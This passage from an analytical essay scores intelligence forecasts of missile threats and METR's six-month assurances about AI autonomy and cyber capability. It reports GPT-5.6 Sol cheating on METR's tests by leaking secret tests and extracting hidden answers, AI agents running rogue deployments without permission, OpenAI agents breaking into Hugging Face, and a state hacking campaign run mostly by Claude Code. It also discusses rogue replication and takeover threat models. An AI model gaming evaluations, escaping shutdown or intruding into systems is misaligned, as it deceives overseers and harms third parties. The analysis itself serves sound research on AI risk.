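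The Rumsfeld Commission argued that new missile states no longer followed the American and Soviet pattern. These states didn't need missiles that were accurate, safe and reliable by American standards, so they could skip much of the work. In another case of mirror-imaging, analysts had expected North Korea to test its medium-range No Dong missile repeatedly before deploying it, but North Korea apparently deployed the missile after a single successful flight. The commissioners also objected to calling foreign help a "wild card", because they considered it an established fact.

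The commissioners asked which things a country still lacked for a first long-range flight and where it might get them, rather than measuring how far it had come. They found that estimates based narrowly on what analysts knew had lagged behind the real programmes by two to eight years. Their method is good at finding routes that a trend would not reveal, but it doesn't show how likely a country is to take any of them. They described several shortcuts, including buying complete missiles and launching shorter-range ones from ships, but gave no odds for them.

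On 31 August 1998, weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, to try to put a satellite into orbit. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not known it existed, and the launch seemed to vindicate Rumsfeld.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) gives a more complicated account. In 1994 the agencies had predicted that North Korea would test a rocket with intercontinental range in the mid to late 1990s. It did so roughly on time, but they had expected a larger two-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-2. They had expected tests to begin too early and had underestimated the smaller rocket that North Korea tested, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

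In the same 1999 estimate, the agencies moved towards the Rumsfeld Commission's view. They projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. They also emphasized missiles that countries "could" develop. Some of their own analysts objected in the introduction that this gave too much credence to implausible developments.

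The agencies also lowered the threshold from a missile's deployment to its first flight test. This made sense after the No Dong, since a country might threaten others with a missile it had tested only once. But it also moved the projected dates forward by a few years, so the threat appeared to have grown faster than it had. Thielmann argues in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that the agencies changed their tone partly to placate their critics in Congress. He had been a State Department intelligence official, and his old bureau was the main dissenter.

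The agencies still assumed no significant political or economic changes. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that this assumption might lead them to overestimate threats from developing countries. Less than four years later, the United States invaded Iraq and removed one of the three governments in the forecast.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
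| NIE 95-19, November 1995 | No new country able to reach the contiguous United States within 15 years | None known by November 2010 |
| Rumsfeld Commission, July 1998 | North Korea and Iran able to strike the United States within about five years of a decision | No ICBM test by either country by July 2003 |
| NIE, September 1999 | ICBM threat from North Korea "most likely" by 2015 | First ICBM test in July 2017 |
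| NIE, September 1999 | ICBM threat from Iran "probably" by 2015 | No ICBM test by 2015 |
| NIE, September 1999 | ICBM threat from Iraq "possibly" by 2015 | No ICBM test by 2015 |
| Briefings to the Trump administration, early 2017 | At least four years before North Korea could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead | ICBM tests in July and November 2017 |

NIE 95-19's forecast was correct. Snyder's *U.S. Assessments of North Korean Missile Capabilities Since 2011* reports that in January 2011, two months after the forecast window closed, Gates, by then defence secretary, said North Korea could have a missile able to hit the continental United States in five years. Because the agencies had in effect put the risk at zero, they earned a perfect Brier score of zero. If they had put it at 7%, they would have scored 0.005, so admitting the risk would have made their score only slightly worse.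 The trend did break within the window, when North Korea added a third stage to the Taepo Dong-1, but that wasn't enough to produce a working ICBM.

The Rumsfeld Commission's estimate is harder to score because it counts from a decision. Thielmann counted from the date of the report. He found that by the summer of 2003 none of the new missile states had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM, and concluded that the commissioners had been wrong about these countries' intentions, their speed or both. However, a writer for the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, argued in *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* that the findings had held up, citing a leaked assessment that North Korea could make a nuclear warhead small enough for a missile. This evidence was weak, because in 2013 the director of national intelligence had said that a Defense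 Intelligence Agency assessment with the same conclusion did not represent the view of the intelligence agencies as a whole.

A better defence of the Commission's report would count the years from a later date. Kim Jong-un, who took power in North Korea in late 2011, had by 2013 made nuclear weapons as high a priority as the economy, and the country first flew an ICBM about four years later. Brookings' *North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Programs* (2018) dates the results of his decision to 2017, but it identifies the decision itself only in hindsight, which is too late for planning. Readers in 1998 also had good reason to think the count had already begun, since the Commission wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now" pursuing missiles that could directly threaten American territory. The report was a false alarm for anyone who prepared for an ICBM by 2003.

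The 1999 estimate did fairly well on North Korea, whose first ICBM test came 18 months after the end of 2015. A generous scorer might count the rocket that put a North Korean satellite into orbit in December 2012 as an ICBM, because the agencies considered space rockets to have inherent ICBM capability. But a satellite launcher, unlike an ICBM, doesn't have to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere.

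The estimate was a false alarm on Iran, though the word "probably" hid wide disagreement among analysts. Some thought an Iranian ICBM test was likely before 2010, while others gave it less than an even chance by 2015. If "probable" means 60%, as Smith has it, the estimate scores 0.36, while a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.16. In a later edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community recorded one agency's view that an Iranian ICBM threat before 2015 was unlikely, which proved correct.

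Members of Congress used the majority's date to press for expensive defences, according to The National Interest's *It’s Official*, and often ignored that it referred to a first test, not a working weapon. The Pentagon kept a version of the date that could hardly be proved wrong. *Pentagon Changes Its Assessment of Iran’s ICBM Prospects* (Grego, 2014) shows that the Pentagon was still reporting in 2013 that "with sufficient foreign assistance" Iran "may be technically capable" of an ICBM test by 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Evaluating the Latest Iranian ICBM Threat Assessment* criticised the phrase "could probably" as similarly vague, since it might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

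### North Korea in 2017

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, intelligence agencies told his administration that it had upwards of four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead, according to a January 2018 *New York Times* article that WRAL republished as *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*. One official recalled estimates of 2020 or even 2022. North Korea tested its first ICBM on 4 July 2017, less than six months into Trump's term, and in November tested one that could reach all of the United States.

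The recent trend had supported a long estimate. In 2016, seven of North Korea's eight tests of the intermediate-range Musudan missile had failed, perhaps partly because of American sabotage. That October, Kim stopped testing the Musudan and switched to a more reliable engine based on an old Soviet design. Analysts who had extrapolated from the failures were basing their estimates on a missile that North Korea had abandoned. There had been some warning, though. Brookings notes that engine ground tests in 2016 foreshadowed the later breakthroughs.

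Senior intelligence officials told the *Times* that they had made two mistakes. They had assumed North Korea would take about as long to master the rocketry as other countries had during the Cold War, underestimating its access to computer modelling and foreign expertise. They had also misjudged Kim, who gave the programme a higher priority than his father and grandfather had. Nineteen years earlier, the Rumsfeld Commission had criticised the assumption about timing.

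Intelligence officials disputed the *Times*'s conclusion. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence said that North Korea's progress was within the range of the agencies' projections and that they had expected the tests. Two military intelligence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, also disagreed that the episode was an intelligence failure. Bollfrass pointed out in Good Authority that the agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland around this time.

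Whether the assurance was accurate again depends on the threshold. The reported assurance was about a nuclear warhead reaching a city, and the 2017 tests did not prove that a North Korean warhead could survive re-entry. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought North Korea needed at least two more years. If he was right, the 2020 date was reasonable for a proven weapon. But if a president took "four years" to mean the time until an ICBM test, that test was in fact less than six months away. Some former Obama administration officials conceded that the agencies' estimate of North Korea's progress had reduced the pressure to strengthen missile defences and enforce sanctions.

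Some estimates also erred in the other direction. In April and October 2015, the admiral in charge of defending North America said that North Korea could already hit the United States with a nuclear weapon. He was referring to the KN-08, a missile that North Korea had displayed in parades but not flight-tested. Between those statements, the White House denied that North Korea could make a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

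### Outside help

Foreign help can break a trend because it lets a country skip work that analysts are waiting to see. In the 1999 estimate, for example, Iraq would probably need until the end of the following decade to develop a long-range missile by itself. With North Korean engines, it could test one by the middle of that decade. If it bought the whole missile, it could have a launch capability within months.

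North Korea both sold and received help with missiles. After the Soviet Union collapsed, impoverished missile scientists went there or helped from abroad. Former American officials told the *Times* they had almost certainly missed important transfers of technology. Satellites can photograph test stands but cannot detect digital copies of designs, which another official said would fit on a thumb drive.

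The best-known supplier of nuclear technology was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who helped build Pakistan's bomb and then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bollfrass writes that British and American intelligence were watching Khan while he was still importing parts for Pakistan, yet underestimated Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass found that estimates were generally less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though supply chains might seem easier to track.

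But foreign help does not guarantee rapid progress. Libya bought much of what it needed to enrich uranium, got little use out of it and gave up its programme in 2003. Iran flew a version of the No Dong in 1998, with Russian as well as North Korean help, and still had not tested an ICBM 17 years later. The Gates panel had anticipated this, arguing that fitting foreign parts into a working missile would take a long time. In the formula, outside help is a good reason to raise b, but p1 depends on whether the country can use what it gets.

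### Good reasoning and good luck

If the total risk really is 6.8%, the capability will arrive in about one window in 15, even when an agency has stated the risk correctly. An agency that always says "never" will be right the other 14 times. An agency can therefore reason well and still be wrong, or build an excellent record with careless forecasts.

NIE 95-19 shows that a forecast can get the date right and still mislead a government about how much warning it will have. Some of its assumptions held, since no country is known to have sold an ICBM. But the assumption that an ICBM needs about five years of flight tests looks poor after 2017, when North Korea took less than five months to go from its first ICBM test to testing one that could reach the whole United States. Even if those missiles were unreliable, a government that counted on five years of visible testing would have had far less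 time than it expected. The Rumsfeld Commission was less accurate about timing but better understood how a poor country might take a shortcut.

The agencies' 1994 forecast is an even clearer case of a date that was right for the wrong reasons. After the Taepo Dong-1 launch, the agencies published an account of which parts of the forecast had failed, rather than counting it as a success because the date was right. They concluded that they were better at warning that a country was developing an ICBM than at describing the missile it would build.

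## METR's six-month statements on AI autonomy

METR's November 2025 assurance is easier to examine than most missile estimates because METR published the calculation behind it. METR started from its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered two dangers that OpenAI's systems might create over the next six months. One was that they would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or cause a rapid "intelligence explosion" in some other way. The other, which METR calls rogue replication, was that they could keep themselves running without humans and evade attempts to shut them down.

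METR chose these two because it sees both as steps towards an AI takeover, in which AI overpowers human governments. It reasoned that a takeover is unlikely while AI can do neither, though it acknowledged other possible routes, such as AI sabotaging the company that develops it.

### What a time horizon measures

METR had no direct test for a tenfold speed-up, so it relied on a proxy, the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had proposed that March. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, of the form

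p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The curve predicts success on about 70% of one-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks. METR also tested the model and an early version of it on two projects, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game, that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. They made ten attempts in total and all failed, which would happen about one time in six if each attempt had a 16% chance of success.

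A horizon of 2h42m refers to tasks that take people that long. It doesn't mean the AI can run unattended for that long or do half of a programmer's job, since real jobs include many things METR's tasks leave out.

Long tasks are also scarce. Of the 170 tasks in METR's suite in November 2025, only 14 took people eight hours or more. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 long ones, but it had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

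### The GPT-5 statement

METR made its first statement of this kind on 7 August 2025, with its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It found it very unlikely that further "incremental development" would lead to either danger without a dramatic break in the trend or a risky change in how the models worked or what they could access. It defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, which had raised the time horizon from about 1h34m to 2h18m. Another improvement of the same proportion would raise it to about 3h20m, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within that limit.

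This assurance had no end date and would have been hard to disprove. If OpenAI had built a far stronger model a month later, METR could have replied that the improvement wasn't incremental. METR itself recognised the circularity, and in November it switched to a period of calendar time, which anyone can check.

In August, METR had also considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI. It left most of that topic out in November because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the company. In a progress report covering the summer, METR (2025) had already warned that extending its approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

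### From 2h42m to 13h25m

METR's November calculation had four steps:

1. It measured the current model. The 95% confidence interval around 2h42m ran from 75 minutes to 5h50m. The result lay between what METR would have expected if horizons doubled every seven months, the long-term pace, and every four months, the more recent one.
2. It estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. To capture the uncertainty, METR used a bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the existing data and repeats the calculation on each. Every sample gave a growth rate and a starting horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
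3. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
4. It projected each sample forward and, for every future date, took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one sample in 40 exceeded.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed most other extrapolation methods would give results below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its upper limit.

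The worst case is five times the measured horizon, or about 2.3 doublings. A plain projection to the end of April, with the 60 extra days but without the statistical caution, gives about 5.5 hours if horizons double every seven months and 9.5 hours if they double every four. METR's worst case was therefore only about 40% above the faster projection. If OpenAI's horizons had begun doubling twice as often, the same projection would have given between 11 and 34 hours.

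The percentile covers the uncertainty in METR's measurements and in past growth rates. It does not include the chance that the trend breaks, *b* in the trend-break formula, which METR excluded with the words "if trends hold". METR acknowledged that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

Two later analyses examine the data behind these statements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's models passed through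 the easier range between GPT-4 and o3, so METR's growth rates include some of this easier progress. By itself, that would have made the worst case too high, which is the safer direction of error for an assurance.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little when comparing a forecast with a later score, because both would shift together, but it matters more for the claim that 20 hours is a safe level, which depends on what 20 hours of human work involves.

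### From 20 hours to low risk

A forecast in hours is useful for judging danger only if someone explains how many hours would be dangerous. METR argued that models with a 50% horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time at projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of noughts and crosses. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would also fail more than one time in five at research tasks that take a person a day.

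It added that agents did worse in practice than on tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems yet make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An early 2025 METR study had found little or no productivity gain from AI for experienced open-source programmers, even though it could by then do many hour-long tasks.

On the research danger, METR argued that if people must still spend a fraction r of the original time checking and correcting the AI's work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/r. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires r to be below 10%, which means AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. METR thought that reviewing AI-written code took more than 10% of the original time, at least in some areas. On rogue replication, METR pointed to the difficulty of the setting, since an AI hiding from the police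 and fraud investigators would need to carry out complex operations reliably while people tried to stop it.

METR's 20-hour threshold is the weak point, because nothing changes suddenly at 20 hours. On METR's curve, a model with the worst-case horizon of 13h25m would complete about 40% of 20-hour tasks. An AI company could run such a model several times on each task and keep the attempts that passed its checks, so it could still save a great deal of labour despite the 60% failure rate. METR had stronger evidence in its argument about review time and in the gap between tests and real work, neither of which depends on whether the limit is 13 hours or 20.

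Reliability also lagged further than METR had assumed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released days after METR's statement, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR had allowed for a fourfold gap between the two, but the actual gap was more than tenfold.

### Checking the forecast

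METR continued to publish time horizons during and after the window, so readers can compare its forecast of the proxy with its later measurements. Most of the later figures come from the enlarged task suite.

| Model | Company | Date | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2h42m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 4h49m, later 5h20m |
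| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours, later revised to about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours by the standard method |

METR's forecast for OpenAI held when measured by METR's standard method. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached less than half the worst-case time horizon of 13h25m, close to what a seven-month doubling time would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol was still below 13h25m in June, after the six months had ended.

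Across the whole industry, however, the best model did exceed METR's worst-case figure. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above it, though the revised estimate was below it. Claude Mythos Preview then passed it in April. This doesn't count as an error by METR, which had made no claim about Anthropic. But a government that treated the worst-case figure as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within five months.

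OpenAI did not stay in the lead for long after METR's statement, which made the limit easier to stay under. Multiplying Claude Opus 4.5's first measured horizon by the same factor of five gives a limit of about 24 hours. Mythos Preview's 16 hours would have been well under that, but METR could not have argued, as it did, that the limit was below 20 hours.

Changes to the test also complicate the comparison. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2h18m to 3h34m, though the model had not changed. METR published no new figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If that model's horizon had risen by the same proportion, the worst case would have become about 21 hours, and the central estimate for Mythos Preview might not have exceeded it. The doubling time since 2023 also shortened, from 165 days to 131, which would have raised the worst case further. A forecast made with one version of a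 test needs to be recalculated when the test changes, because otherwise the comparison will partly reflect the new tasks.

METR was also forecasting near the limit of what it could measure. It had combined the best result that any agent achieved on each task into one imaginary agent, whose time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15h35m without seven problematic tasks. No real agent could have matched that in a single attempt at each task. A model at 13h25m would have solved so many of the tasks that its score would have depended on the few it failed.

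### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR could no longer tell whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below the autonomy threshold. The model cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In some cases it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to judge its final submission. In another case it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

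METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. None of the three treatments measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have done some of those tasks properly, and counting it as success gives too high a figure if it couldn't.

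The problem had existed on a smaller scale in November 2025. METR had found 14 cases of cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 385 attempts. Counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon from about 2h45m to 3h48m, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This uncertainty also affects the forecast window, because OpenAI may have had GPT-5.6 Sol before the window closed. METR had assumed that OpenAI might have a model 60 days before releasing it. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so on the same assumption OpenAI could have had the model by 27 April. In that case, the November forecast was right if cheating counts as failure, and wrong if METR discards the cheating or counts it as success. The forecast for OpenAI's best internal model therefore can't be scored with confidence.

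METR relied partly on the long-term trend when it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The trend is weaker evidence here than it was in November, because METR measured each new model to find out whether the trend still held.

### Did either danger appear?

Neither danger is known to have appeared by 19 May 2026, when the six months ended. This is consistent with METR's argument, even though the most capable AI systems reached or passed the forecast limit on the proxy. METR had claimed that AI below 20 hours was too weak to be dangerous in these ways, without claiming that AI above 20 hours would be dangerous.

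The evidence on the tenfold speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned even a fourfold gain. It proposed a demanding test of such claims, asking whether a company would give up all its AI assistance in exchange for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. If so, the leading companies were less than halfway to METR's threshold, and the assurance held by a wide margin.

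The margin was smaller for rogue replication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in the middle of the window. By then, agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human permission, though not a highly robust one. This falls short of rogue replication, since such agents might run on the company's own computers and disappear once somebody noticed them. But METR had called rogue replication "very unlikely" four months earlier, and readers of that statement might not have expected AI to be able to take a first step towards it so soon.

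METR published the report in May and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The break-in doesn't make the November assurance false, because it happened two months after the period the assurance covered, and breaking into a company's systems is only part of rogue replication, which also requires an AI to hold on to resources while people try to shut it down. The break-in also doesn't fully confirm the May warning, which was about how well a rogue deployment could survive countermeasures. It was closer to the kind of sabotage that METR had left out in November.

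The reasoning from time horizons has a gap, because a horizon describes one agent making one attempt. If an agent has only a 1% chance of getting past a barrier, 500 agents trying independently would almost certainly include one that succeeds (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is 99.3%). Agents that share what they learn may need even fewer attempts. Low reliability is therefore less reassuring when agents can fail and try again, though it remains reassuring when a single mistake can expose the whole group, as it would for AI trying to stay hidden for months. This made METR's argument stronger for rogue replication than it would have been for a break-in.

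### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's November statement was conditional on trends continuing, and at Anthropic they probably didn't. In its October 2026 assessment, METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The acceleration therefore began around the time METR was extrapolating from past growth at OpenAI.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its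 later growth, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

A single model could account for part of the change. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two months, and that this jump may have been temporary if Anthropic had used an unusual amount of computing power to train the model. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration as a whole.

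METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its former level. That is just under a doubling, so both statements can be true, though METR's uncertainty extends well above two.

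A doubled pace of progress is also a different quantity from the tenfold speed-up of researchers in METR's November threshold. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so making researchers faster speeds up progress by less. In a simple model, multiplying research labour by s multiplies the pace of progress by s^α, where α is below 1. A doubled pace then implies that researchers are effectively four times as fast if α is 0.5, or about ten times as fast if α is 0.3. Nobody knows the right value. Redwood's doubts about a fourfold gain are a reason to think that Anthropic was far from tenfold, but the October estimate alone can't establish that. METR's threshold would have been easier to check if METR had stated it as a pace of progress.

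### From forecasts to descriptions

METR's later evaluations no longer include a six-month assurance like the one it gave in November. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, METR (2026) set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions concern the present or the past. Over ten working days, METR tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of judging conceptual arguments.

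The same change appears in METR's statements about two Claude Mythos models. In June, METR judged Claude Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects spanning several weeks. In a summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 published in November, METR (2026) thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but said it was uncertain. Both judgments apply to finished models, not to whatever the company builds next.

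The retreat is reasonable, because the November method needed a trustworthy horizon to start from, a steady trend and a limit low enough to be safe, and by the autumn of 2026 METR no longer had any of them. But METR's earlier argument for looking ahead still applies, because both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases a model. Readers who want to know about the next six months now have to extrapolate themselves.

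METR has also been rebuilding the measure. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

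These results support the part of the November argument that has held up best, that high scores on checkable tasks overstate what AI can do in real research. They are weaker support for a forecast, because METR has tracked models' progress in judgement for much less time than their progress in programming. METR did look ahead in its October assessment of Anthropic, but Lorica reports that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the assessment offered no assurance.

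## Assurances about cyberattack and biological weapons

METR forecast what AI might do on its own. Governments, companies and expert panels have also forecast how people might use AI, especially to hack or to make biological weapons. These forecasts are harder to score, because an attack happens only if someone wants to carry it out, and the victims may never learn how much of the work AI did.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave assurances about cyberattack in January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, and again in May 2025. OpenAI instead predicted that a dangerous capability would arrive, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which it published the day before METR's evaluation of the same model.

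| Issued by | Exact words | Window | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | To the end of 2024 | Apparently held |
| NCSC, May 2025 | "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" | To the start or the end of 2027 | Cannot yet be scored |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Models would "cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future" | None stated | OpenAI was treating its new models as High by July 2026 |

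An end-to-end attack covers every stage, from finding a way in to stealing data or doing damage. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, whether by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

### What the NCSC meant by "unlikely"

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", which means about 25–35% on the probability scale it shares with British intelligence analysts. Under the C/L rule, a risk of around 30% justifies a precaution costing a quarter of the loss it prevents, so the judgment was much less reassuring than "unlikely" sounds in ordinary speech. The forecast's Brier score will be about 0.09 if no such attack arrives and 0.49 if one does.

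The end date is less precise. "To 2027" could mean until 1 January or 31 December 2027, so the window could last 20 months or 32.

The NCSC also wrote that technical surprise was "likely", or 55–75% on the same scale. The two judgments are consistent only if at most about half of the possible surprises would lead to full automation. In January 2024 the NCSC had assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. The later version was more useful because readers no longer had to account for the risk of a trend break themselves.

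The 2024 judgment about advanced uses appears to have held, since no advanced use of AI in a real attack that year is publicly known. But the NCSC left "advanced" largely undefined, giving the generation of advanced malware as an example. One of the same document's forecasts for the two years to January 2026 looks too low. The NCSC expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

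### A campaign that AI mostly ran

In November 2025, with about two months of that period left, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, including lateral movement, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have login details that did not work. Anthropic saw this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

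The campaign is evidence for the NCSC's May 2025 judgment, because skilled people still had to take part. But it also shows how dangerous AI can be before it fully automates attacks. If people do only 10–20% of the work, a team can run five to ten times as many attacks, by the same arithmetic that METR applied to researchers. This puts companies with weak defences at greater risk even if a human still approves the final step.

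### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

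*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AISI, called the model a step up from earlier ones. *That Mythos moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no AI could do before April 2025. It also became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. AISI cautioned that the simulated networks were small and relatively weakly defended.

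Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploit writing. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch says that commentators who saw little difference between the two models were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that were too easy for both models.

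The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in AI model credits, so the organisations were also searching much harder. The developers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that were not real. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was mainly better at judging which ones were real and serious.

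A seven-month jump is longer than METR's six-month window, so a single release could overtake a six-month assurance based on the trend. Mowshowitz, however, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend once you allow for its greater size and the time that had passed, though he adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a trend break. Someone relying on a forecast would have been equally surprised whether or not the trend broke.

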